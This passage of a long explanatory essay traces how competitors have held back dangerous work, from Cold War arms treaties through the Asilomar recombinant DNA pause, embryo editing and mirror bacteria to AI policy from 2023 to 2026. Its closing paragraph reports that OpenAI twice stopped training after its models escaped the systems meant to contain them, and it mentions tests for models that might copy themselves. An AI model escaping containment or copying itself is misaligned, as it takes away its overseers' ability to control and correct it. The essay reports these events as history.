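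The most plausible account combines the three. Economic trouble gave Gorbachev a motive to end the race, new thinking led him to believe that concessions were safe, and Reagan was willing to accept them. The freeze movement made negotiation politically attractive in the United States but had little effect on the treaty's timing. In the game's terms, a safety-first narrative seems to have raised C for Gorbachev, and visible actions such as the test halt and inspections then made cooperation easier.

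### Whom the public could press

Western campaigners could vote, march and threaten politicians' careers, but Soviet citizens had no comparable way to put pressure on their government. When a few Muscovites formed an independent peace group in June 1982, the authorities harassed its members, and in August they confined one founder, Sergei Batovrin, to a psychiatric hospital. Public pressure could therefore have produced unilateral American restraint, as Reagan warned. Forsberg's demand for a bilateral freeze answered that objection in principle, but her movement had no means of making Moscow agree.

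The ideas instead reached Soviet policy through a few well-placed scientists, and only because Gorbachev, the new leader, wanted to hear them. The Communist Party had chosen him mainly to revive the country. If it had chosen another candidate in 1985, the same scientists might have had much less influence, even with the same contacts.

### What became of the treaties

The INF Treaty lasted until August 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile, which Russia denied. The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty had cut long-range forces, and the New START treaty of 2010 limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. New START expired on 5 February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) says this left the two arsenals without binding limits for the first time in decades, with no active negotiations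 on new ones. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* mentions reports that the two governments had agreed to keep talking, but says both seem poised to deploy more weapons.

The US and Russian arsenals remain far below their 1986 level. Von Hippel and colleagues estimate that the world total has probably risen by a few hundred warheads in the past three years because China is expanding its arsenal. China was never a party to the INF Treaty or New START.

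## Researchers who paused their own work: recombinant DNA, human embryo editing and mirror life

The arms races were contests between governments, which could sign treaties and send inspectors. Biologists also compete, for discoveries, patents and prizes, and some have tried to hold back techniques they thought too dangerous. In 1974 molecular biologists paused certain gene-splicing experiments for seven months. In 2015 leading researchers asked colleagues not to create gene-edited babies, but in 2018 one scientist announced that he had done so. Since 2024 a group of biologists has been trying to prevent anyone from creating mirror-image bacteria, which nobody can make yet.

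### The experiment that Paul Berg gave up

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was learning to make recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different species. His laboratory worked with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. A graduate student, Janet Mertz, planned to put SV40 genes into *E. coli*, a bacterium common in laboratories and in the human gut. When she described the plan at a summer course, her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. Pollack called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition", because a virus that laboratories were handling might cause human cancer (Fredrickson 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*).

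Berg consulted other scientists and postponed the experiment that autumn. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, he could not say for certain that he and his staff were safe.

But by the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) had a simpler way to splice DNA. They used plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria can exchange. Other laboratories asked for the plasmids, and Time's *DOOMSDAY* reports that some requests came from scientists planning the same kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up. As in the worked example, a pause by one competitor left the others free to go ahead.

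### The pause of 1974

Scientists who heard about the new method at a conference in June 1973 asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the risks. The Academy turned to Berg, who met six colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in April 1974. *Science* published their letter on 26 July. Its eleven signers included Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA.

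In their 1974 letter *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins. The second would join DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They also advised caution with other animal DNA and asked for an international meeting early the next year. They acknowledged that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

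Many scientists protested the pause, but the National Library of Medicine says that it was "universally observed". Berg and Singer (1995) say the same in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, though both helped organize the response. Nobody inspected laboratories, but a scientist who broke the pause would have had to publish the result to get credit for it, and rivals would have noticed.

The pause was easier to keep because it covered a short list of experiments, so a laboratory could tell whether it was complying, and because the planned meeting gave scientists a date to wait for. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* finds that private actors are more likely to restrain themselves when the field is small, the risk is easy to see, and journals and respected scientists support the effort. Restraint is also more likely when the government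 seems likely to step in otherwise. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded most of this research and could withhold money, although no formal rules existed until 1976.

Scientists who controlled the materials also had some power. In 1971 Andrew Lewis, a young NIH virologist, was reluctant to share hybrid viruses unless recipients acknowledged the possible hazards and took precautions. Watson, who ran Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory and wanted samples, listed ways he could force Lewis to hand them over. Lewis supplied them the next month, but the NIH eventually adopted precautions of the kind he wanted. The episode also shows how competitive the field was before the pause.

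### What Asilomar decided

The meeting took place at the Asilomar conference center in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg chose the participants, about 150 molecular biologists, 60 of them from outside the United States. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they file no stories until the meeting ended. David Baltimore, one of the organizers, warned the scientists that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to.

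The researchers also worried about what outsiders might do to them. *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2015) was written by one of four non-scientists at the meeting. His task was to explain how severely society would punish the researchers if a dangerous organism escaped and caused harm.

The participants decided, though not unanimously, to resume most of the work under safeguards that matched the estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) described four levels of containment.

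| Level | Expected danger | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Well understood and very small | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New organisms unlikely to be much more harmful than the originals | Restricted access, no sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth |
| Moderate | A significant chance of disease or ecological damage | Gloves, negative air pressure, microbes that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
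| High | Possibly severe disease or ecological damage | Air locks, showers, treated waste, microbes tested for their inability to spread |

Scientists at the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA considered weakened microbes the most important safeguard, because any that escaped the lab would probably die. They kept some experiments off limits, including those with DNA from highly dangerous germs or with genes for toxins. They also recognized that many of the hazards might prove smaller than they feared.

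The NIH turned the recommendations into guidelines in July 1976. Each experiment needed set levels of physical containment, from P1 to P4, and biological containment, from EK1 to EK3. At EK2, only about one bacterium in 100 million could be expected to survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines applied only to NIH-funded research, so private companies could legally ignore them. Congress debated several bills but passed none, although a few places, including Cambridge, Massachusetts, adopted their own rules.

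As scientists learned more, the NIH relaxed the guidelines. Berg and Singer report that by 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated and some American high schools taught them.

### Patents, missing subjects and a false alarm

The pause did not stop the competition to profit from gene splicing. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, four months after the two had signed the letter. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how two of their collaborators refused to sign away their claims to the invention. Berg knew about the application and worried that publicity would distract from the safety talks. A Stanford official noted that it was awkward to seek a patent while advising other scientists to "go slow".

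Boyer co-founded Genentech in April 1976, and several groups were soon racing to make human insulin in bacteria. In 1977 a rumour led UCSF to investigate one of its own laboratories, where a researcher had used a plasmid that the NIH had approved but not yet certified, apparently without knowing the difference. Yi sees little evidence that the rules effectively controlled these commercial races. This mistake is weak evidence that the rules failed generally, but it suggests that compliance was harder once a valuable product was within reach.

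Critics also objected to the choice of participants. The organizers considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and the control of research, but left him out. Baltimore told participants not to discuss the genetic engineering of humans or military uses. Berg and Singer later said the exclusion was deliberate because time was short and such applications seemed remote. This explanation is more convincing for human engineering than for weapons, since the Soviet government was secretly bringing the new molecular biology into its weapons programme at about that time.

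Others think the scientists worried too much. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, says that researchers had by then done hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health, and that those who had seen no risk were right. Katja Grace studied the episode for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of AI. According to the institute's *New report* (2015), she found that experts still disagree about whether the scientists should have known better at the time, and that the conference seems to have improved laboratory safety in general and may have averted regulation.

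The good outcome doesn't prove that the pause was a mistake. In 1974 nobody had tested whether the new organisms could spread, and a seven-month delay was minor compared with the harm that some scientists feared. Keeping the strict rules after the evidence had changed would have been a mistake, but the NIH relaxed them.

But the people who raised the alarm faced years of public anger and threats of legislation. In March 1977, Berg told a television interviewer that speaking out had been right in 1974 but that he did not know whether he would do it again (Distillations). Scientists who watched this may have concluded that it was safer to keep their doubts to themselves.

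### Embryo editing and He Jiankui

In their 1995 article, Berg and Singer also discussed changing the genes in human eggs, sperm or embryos, which children would inherit and pass on. They wrote that many scientists thought nobody should even consider this without clear medical benefit and complete assurance of safety. Researchers gave up little by following this norm while the technique was not yet practical. In 2012 scientists described CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, and it soon made embryo editing practical.

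Jennifer Doudna, one of CRISPR's inventors, gathered a small group in California in January 2015 that included Berg and Baltimore. In March they published a call in *Science* that supported laboratory research but strongly discouraged anyone from using the technique to produce children. A month later, a Chinese team reported that it had edited human embryos that could not have developed into babies. In December the organizers of an international summit in Washington said it would be irresponsible to use the technique to produce children until scientists had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed.

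In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The girls' father had HIV, but fertility clinics already had a reliable way to prevent infection, so the editing exposed the girls to unknown risks for very little medical benefit. A third edited child was born the following year.

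The norm failed partly because nobody was responsible for enforcing it. Several American scientists had known about He Jiankui's plans, and some had advised him against them, but none warned the public. In 1971 a private objection had been enough because Berg was willing to listen. He Jiankui also needed few collaborators, since fertility clinics already had the equipment and expertise to handle embryos. His application for ethical approval compared the expected achievement to in vitro fertilization, which had won a Nobel Prize.

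The norm had more effect after He Jiankui's experiment. Scientists at a summit in Hong Kong condemned the experiment within days, his university dismissed him, and no scientific journal published his results. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in December 2019, and China later made it a crime to implant edited embryos. He became famous as a warning to others. When the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos too, his country's health ministry called the plan premature.

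Some of the caution about embryo editing may be fading. In May 2025 three professional and industry groups called for a ten-year moratorium on using edited embryos to start pregnancies, but later that year two American start-ups, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, said they were researching embryo editing as a way to prevent inherited disease.

In 2004, Berg doubted that a meeting like Asilomar could settle the debate over altering human embryos. He argued that the scientists of 1975 had acted before an organized opposition formed, and that they all wanted the research to continue. The disagreements over altering embryos are religious and ethical, and more safety data would not settle them.

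### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its DNA from "right-handed" units and its proteins from "left-handed" ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. It could not evolve from existing life, so someone would have to build it in a laboratory. Mirror bacteria were still hypothetical in July 2026 (Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*).

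In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). The immune system recognizes germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, and it might not recognize reversed shapes. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted being cut into the fragments that immune cells recognize, and did not reliably trigger antibody production.

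A mirror bacterium might also have few natural enemies. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest it. It would have trouble using some common nutrients, but Adamala and colleagues think it could find enough of those that have no handedness. In the worst case they describe, which they cannot rule out, it would spread through many ecosystems and kill a large share of plant and animal species.

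Most of the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria had initially been sceptical of the danger, and some had hoped to create the bacteria themselves. Kate Adamala, the warning's lead author, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up. These scientists were arguing against their own earlier plans, so their warning is harder to dismiss as an attempt to hold back competitors.

"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" recommended banning research aimed at creating mirror bacteria and asked funders to say they will not pay for it. It also recommended that nobody be allowed to make a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. It would not restrict research on individual mirror molecules, because that work may lead to drugs that last longer in the body.

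At Asilomar, scientists had relied on weakened organisms and secure laboratories. Adamala and colleagues argued that neither justified making mirror bacteria, because laboratories have accidents and, once one mirror bacterium existed, other people could copy the method without the safeguards. Organizers of a meeting for Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary wrote in *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment* that scientists in 1975 equated physical containment with safety, an approach that doesn't help with organisms people intend to release.

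The scientists thought the ability to create mirror life was at least ten years away. In *The story of mirror life* (2025), estimates range from 10 to 50 years, and Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate who signed the warning, says the timing depends on how many steps prove difficult. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* argues that progress in synthetic biology and AI is shortening the time left to agree on safeguards.

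### Commitments so far, and the objections

Researchers held conferences on mirror life in Paris and Manchester in 2025 and in Singapore on 28 September 2026. According to *Опасность зеркальной жизни* (2026), on the Russian-language news site kz24.news, the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned that year that mirror life could have catastrophic consequences. In July the research organization RAND proposed a strategy to keep anyone in the world from creating mirror life.

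None of these warnings and proposals binds a laboratory. In 2026 *The Economist* was still urging countries to agree not to fund the creation of mirror organisms and to monitor orders for the unusual ingredients, so governments had presumably not reached such an agreement. So far the change has mostly been in what people say, the first of the report's four levels, although Adamala's decision changed what at least one laboratory was trying to build.

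The synthetic biologist John Glass, another signatory, says almost everyone agrees that creating mirror life is a very bad idea. Scientists disagree more about how likely the harm is and how soon to act. British government advisers noted that a reversed structure might help a bacterium escape the immune system but might also make it worse at infecting ordinary cells. Nobody can test the complete organism without making it. When the warning appeared, the biochemist Andrew Ellington objected that the threat was too distant to justify restrictions.

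Sceptics can point to recombinant DNA, where experts also feared an organism that did not yet exist and turned out to be wrong. But the scientists of 1975 could test their fears in stages, starting with weakened bacteria, and relax the rules as they learned. Researchers can study how mirror molecules affect immune cells to narrow the uncertainty, but a mistake with a living mirror bacterium might be irreversible. A needless permanent ban on recombinant DNA would also have meant giving up a large part of modern medicine, whereas Adamala and colleagues see few benefits in mirror bacteria that scientists could not get in other ways.

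### How much depends on a small prize

The small benefit may explain much of the agreement on mirror life. A small benefit means a high C, as it did when the United States gave up biological weapons, so a scientist could give up mirror bacteria without trusting anyone else to do the same.

The recombinant DNA pause shows that researchers will also hold back from valuable work, at least for a while. In 1974 newspapers were already predicting that bacteria would make insulin. But the pause was short, covered only some experiments, and left Stanford free to apply for its patent. It is good evidence that competitors can wait for a safety review, but not that they would give up a profitable technology for good.

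The value of a prize also differs from person to person. Most geneticists saw little to gain from editing an embryo in 2018, but He Jiankui expected a place in history. A ban on mirror life has to stop the one person or government that wants it most, including someone who wants it as a weapon. Other scientists and funders would have more chances to notice and object than they do with embryo editing, because making a mirror bacterium would take large investments and several major advances.

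Agreement is likely to be harder on the steps that lead to a mirror cell. One step is building a mirror-image version of the ribosome, the machinery that cells use to make proteins. Researchers have a good reason to build it because it could help manufacturers produce long-lasting drugs, but it would also bring a mirror cell closer.

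## Artificial intelligence, 2023 to early 2026: a safety story rises and the race story returns

In 1974 biologists around the world put off a short list of experiments at the request of eleven colleagues. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) similarly asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month, for at least six months. No leading developer did, but governments took up AI safety with summits and new agencies. By 2025 many of them had gone back to talking about winning the AI race.

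### Two letters and a summit

Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories in the letter's first days, including Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two smaller AI companies. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Open Letters* lists 31,810. The request was narrow and, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), did not cover all AI research or systems already on the market. The letter also described a race in which laboratories have a reason to cut corners on safety to release products sooner.

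In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers signed it, and so did the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, none of whom had signed the pause letter. The statement contained no specific requests, which probably made it easier to sign.

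In November 2023 the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Like the joint statement by Reagan and Gorbachev in 1985, the declaration had two rivals acknowledge a shared danger, but it did not mention slowing down.

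### Who slowed down

People's stated views changed a great deal. Roussel and colleagues cite 2023 polls in which about 60% of Americans supported the proposed six-month pause and 43% were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction.

Official policy changed too. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, describes how the G7 produced a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers, which included tests for models that might copy themselves. Britain put £100 million into a task force that became its AI Safety Institute. The United States founded its own institute in November 2023, and a year later both belonged to an international network. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to limit the use of AI in nuclear decisions.

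Binding rules were rarer. The European Union's AI Act placed duties on companies that make general-purpose models but did not cap what they could build. California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety tests on powerful models before release, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. China regulated generative AI in 2023. Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, attributes this to worries about ideology and regime security, which is a different danger from the one in the letters.

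There is no sign of a pause at the fourth level, what competitors build. In the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's management declared a "code red", Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI, and Meta and Anthropic released significant models. Some of this happened before the pause letter, so the six months after the letter are a better test. Google said in May 2023 that it was training Gemini, which it later advertised as better than GPT-4 on most tests. The French start-up Mistral raised €105 million in June. Musk, the letter's most famous signatory, announced his own AI company in July.

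The biologists of 1974 needed government money and had to publish their results, but an AI company could train a model in private and sell access to it, and its investors were funding it to get ahead of its competitors. Some executives signed the extinction statement and kept building. Outsiders could not tell whether these executives feared a catastrophe less than they said, or feared it but expected their rivals to carry on.

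### Paris and Washington

The French government hosted the third summit in the series in February 2025 and called it the AI Action Summit. It ended with more than a hundred billion in promised investment. The American vice president, J.D. Vance, complained of "hand-wringing about safety" and warned that too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's statement.

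Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute soon afterwards. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and its new duties included protecting American technology from burdensome foreign regulation. In June the G7 leaders issued a Statement on AI for Prosperity that did not contain the word "safety". Kraus notes that the leaders' main concerns in it were the strain on power grids and the risk of some people missing out on the technology. In July the White House published its AI Action Plan, with a section on removing "red tape", and complained that "too many" international efforts had promoted burdensome rules.

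The reversal was incomplete, since the renamed institutes went on testing models and American states kept passing AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to block most state regulation of AI for ten years, and supporters argued that the country would otherwise lose the race to China. That argument was enough to get the measure through the House, but senators of both parties argued against it, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

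President Trump's return to office explains much of the timing, but Kraus points out that France had changed its position earlier. In 2022 France proposed extending the AI Act to general-purpose models. In late 2023, within weeks of Bletchley, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for them, so that European companies could compete in "the global race of AI". Between those dates, Mistral had become a French champion. One of its co-founders, the former digital minister Cédric O, warned that the costs of complying with the act "could kill Mistral". He was presumably as worried about American rivals as Chinese ones.

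The race narrative had also remained influential in Washington while the safety narrative was at its height. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI (2025)* quotes Axios reporters on their private conversations with Biden's senior officials. The officials had concerns about ethics, misinformation and jobs, but every conversation came back to keeping China from getting ahead. This is the reporters' summary, not a record of any meeting. If it is accurate, then as in 1946, the safety-first narrative was official policy but was not dominant among decision-makers.

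### Anthropic's narrower pledge

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because its pace alarmed them. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, but it revised the promise in February 2026. According to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, the new policy commits Anthropic to delay a potentially catastrophic model "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

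Anthropic originally promised to pause even if its rivals raced, which in the worked example requires a high enough C. Under the revised promise, Anthropic would pause only if it had a clear lead. The promise therefore no longer requires a delay when the leading companies are close together, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

Anthropic could reply that it would achieve little by stopping alone, and its dispute with the Defense Department at about the same time supports this. The company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, while critics say its agreement allows broad military use.

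Max Tegmark, the founder of FLI, blames the companies for the race. He told Axios that it might not have escalated if they had pressed governments to turn their voluntary commitments into law. Unlike Anthropic's own policy, a law would also have bound its rivals, though it is unclear whether Congress would have passed one.

### How companies used the race with China

Technology companies have cited competition with China to support very different requests. Transformer traces the practice to at least 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate, after a scandal over Facebook users' data, that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. The next year his deputy, Sheryl Sandberg, answered critics of Facebook's size with a similar argument.

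Defence contractors used the same argument to sell AI to the Pentagon, whose annual AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that said SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". When the Trump administration invited comments on its AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in every proposal, including one to relax copyright limits on training data. Nvidia, which makes the chips, argued that America would win by selling them abroad, while Anthropic wanted tighter export controls. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, called it an open secret in Washington that "you can get it done" if you attach the word China to anything.

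This shows that companies repeated the story and often profited from it, but it is weaker evidence that they created officials' beliefs. American alarm dates from 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The investigation is also connected to the dispute. Its author based much of it on her own forthcoming paper, and she discloses that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a foundation concerned with global catastrophes.

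The same foundation had funded RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, two research organizations that Transformer credits with helping to shape Biden's policy of denying China advanced chips. Jason Matheny, one of the people behind that policy, had studied risks to human survival at Oxford. Fear of AI therefore contributed to the race narrative as well as the safety one. Someone who warns that AI will soon be powerful enough to end humanity also implies that it would be an extraordinary prize for whoever controlled it. Such a warning makes both the danger and the prize look larger, so it may leave C unchanged.

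In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* the legal scholar Gilad Abiri grants that competition with China raises real security problems and asks whether dropping safety rules would solve them. He thinks the policy needs three things to be true:

- the lead it produces must last;
- safety rules must slow developers down a great deal;
- the security gained by moving faster must outweigh the dangers the rules would have prevented.

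He rejects all three. On the first, he cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. On the second, he relies heavily on findings that well-designed environmental rules can encourage innovation, which are suggestive for AI but not direct evidence. On the third, he expects deregulation to make cyberattacks easier in the near term and biological weapons easier later, and to leave governments without the tools to control still more capable systems.

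His opponents can also use his figure for the performance gap. If China is only months behind, deregulation will not give the United States a lasting lead, but a country that paused alone would lose its place within months.

### The case for staying ahead

Supporters of the race can point to China as a serious competitor. The Bank of China announced AI investment of one trillion yuan (roughly $140 billion), and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Nvidia's shares suffered record losses and a prominent Trump donor called it "AI's Sputnik moment". The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. In 11 of those countries, a clear majority believed China was ahead. The poll suggests that the rivalry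 is more than an American invention, although it measures China's reputation rather than its capability.

Even without a secret government programme, a Chinese company might reach AGI on its own, as American companies hope to, and the Communist Party could then take control of it. People who regard an all-powerful authoritarian state as a catastrophe in itself therefore see losing the race to China as dangerous. In 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that a group of democracies stay ahead by restricting rivals' access to chips, then offer other countries a share of the benefits if they became democratic.

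A lead could also give a developer time for safety work. A developer two years ahead of its nearest rival can spend half a year testing a model without being overtaken, but one that is only a month ahead can't. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a clear leader prefers to pause, which supports this argument. Export controls fit the argument best because they widen the lead by slowing the rival, without requiring anyone at home to hurry.

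The argument works only if the leader uses its lead to work on safety. The Action Plan of 2025 instead set out to remove obstacles to faster development. A national lead would also give no single company time to spare while its American competitors were close behind. In the same model, the laggard may keep racing, so part of the danger would remain even if the leader paused.

### What China's leaders were aiming for

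China's published plans describe a more ordinary purpose for AI than people in the American debate assume. The main national strategy does not mention AGI, and the Five-Year Plan published in March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". In the state newspaper *People's Daily*, the government's economic planning agency compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Transformer that the Communist Party asks what the technology can do for its economic, political and social goals five years from now.

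*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* sets out the argument that the race to AGI is between companies based mostly in the United States. Funding is consistent with this. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Some of China's best-known AI scientists, including Zhu Songchun and Andrew Yao, also doubt that ever larger language models will achieve general intelligence, because they think it requires a body that can act in the physical world.

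But American export controls had made advanced chips scarce in China, and a government short of chips has good reason to favour cheap, practical applications whatever its long-term ambitions. Published plans are also poor evidence of secret ones, as the Soviet biological weapons programme showed. China has reportedly advised its leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, which suggests it regards their knowledge as a strategic asset.

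On the evidence up to early 2026, China's companies wanted AGI and its government wanted to lead in using AI across the economy. Nobody has shown that the leadership had organized a race to superintelligence, though American progress could prompt it to start one. Zeng finds that ChatGPT's success made China anxious about losing ground, so each country was already treating the other's advances as a threat.

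Contacts between the United States and China on AI safety continued at a low level. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* reports that leading Chinese institutions launched a network for AI safety research the same week that Washington pulled back at Paris. Researchers from the two countries were still meeting in March 2026, but their governments were not coordinating on rules or enforcement.

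### Experiments on race framing

In a June 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran an experiment to test whether a story about the race changes what people want. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, published by the Center for the Governance of AI in 2019, describes the experiment.

All the participants read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. A control group read nothing else. Each of the other three groups also read a short news article:

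- a national security official said that America should invest heavily to stay ahead;
- Elon Musk warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war;
- the same warning appeared with an appeal from the physicist Stephen Hawking to use AI for the good of all people.

Participants then said how much they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, even if that made the race worse, and that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some advantages.

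Only the Musk article had a clear effect. It lowered agreement with military investment by 27%, but Zhang and Dafoe do not define this figure further, and they reported no matching rise in support for cooperation. The Hawking article contained the same warning and changed little, which makes the one positive result less secure. Most people mildly agreed with both statements, and the correlation between the two answers was −0.05, so wanting to compete barely predicted whether someone also wanted to cooperate.

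The control group had already read that a race was beginning, so the experiment measured the effect of adding an article to a race narrative, not what happens when people never hear that narrative. It also took place more than four years before ChatGPT was released.

Newer experiments are much smaller or test a different question. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* set the maximum chance of a setback at 10%, 60% or 90%, and players were no more careful at 90% than at 60%. In its fullest analyses, which cover 338 people, the odds of an unsafe choice were almost twice as high after the opponent had made one. This suggests that beliefs about a rival's behaviour, which a race narrative supplies, may influence people more than warnings about risk. But the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and a setback in their game, unlike a shared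 catastrophe, hurt only the player who took the risk.

*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* randomized which participants saw a story about a crisis with China, but its 42 participants all came from one online channel and are too few to support a firm conclusion.

### The superintelligence statement and the polls

In October 2025 FLI went further than its 2023 demand and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until it had "strong public buy-in" and scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Wozniak signed, and the Center for AI Safety soon counted more than 50,000 names. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all signed the extinction statement but did not sign this one.

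FLI's own polling found that most Americans agreed with the demand, and a Reuters/Ipsos poll supported the finding. Other surveys appear to show that the public wants to win the race. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) concluded that public opinion broadly matched the White House's position. In *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* and *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Change Research asked voters to choose between safety and speed.

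| Date | Question | Answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Strict rules even if they slow innovation, or fewer rules? | 62% strict, 20% fewer | Change Research |
| Spring 2025 | How important is American leadership in AI, from 0 to 10? | 72% said 6 or more | RAND |
| October 2025 | Should superintelligence wait until it is demonstrably safe and controllable? | 64% yes | Roussel and colleagues |
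| April 2026 | Stricter rules even if China might take the lead? | A majority yes | Change Research |

The answers are compatible, because people can want their country both to lead and to be careful. The April 2026 result is the most informative, because respondents were told that stricter AI rules might mean losing the lead and most voters still accepted them. In the 1950s, by contrast, most Americans opposed a unilateral halt to nuclear tests. The comparison is loose, however, because stricter rules are a milder step than a halt.

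This support did not become national policy, partly because politicians could cite RAND in favour of racing or Change Research in favour of rules. Few politicians had reason to think that AI safety would decide an election. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that concern was bipartisan and that the public was waiting to see what politicians would do. Some of the concern was local or personal, with 49% of Americans opposed to a new data centre in their area and 41% of workers worried about losing their jobs or hours to AI.

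The opponents of regulation were better organized. In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund, Leading the Future, that raised more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the AI industry.

The word "safety" had also become partisan. Official documents used it for bias and misinformation as well as catastrophic risks, and Kraus describes a common belief among some Republicans that it was a cover for left-wing social policy. Senator Ted Cruz accused one non-profit of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" linked to censorship. So a politician who feared a catastrophe could still reject campaigners' language for it.

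A campaign in the United States or China could not secure a promise from the other country. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed seven countries and found that support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States. But Chinese citizens cannot vote for a treaty or campaign freely for one, just as Soviet citizens could not in the 1980s.

Tegmark thinks regulation may start with a smaller and more familiar harm, the danger chatbots pose to children and teenagers. Evidence of this danger has alarmed politicians on the left and the right, a group he calls the "Bernie to Bannon" coalition. He expects laws that make companies check, before releasing a model, whether it encourages self-harm, and he hopes broader safety tests will follow.

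## Artificial intelligence since June 2026: incidents, pauses and calls to slow down

By early 2026 American officials were again talking mainly about beating China, and Anthropic had narrowed its promise to pause. That summer, many of the people building AI began asking for a way to slow it down. OpenAI also stopped parts of its training twice, each time after its models got out of the systems meant to contain them.

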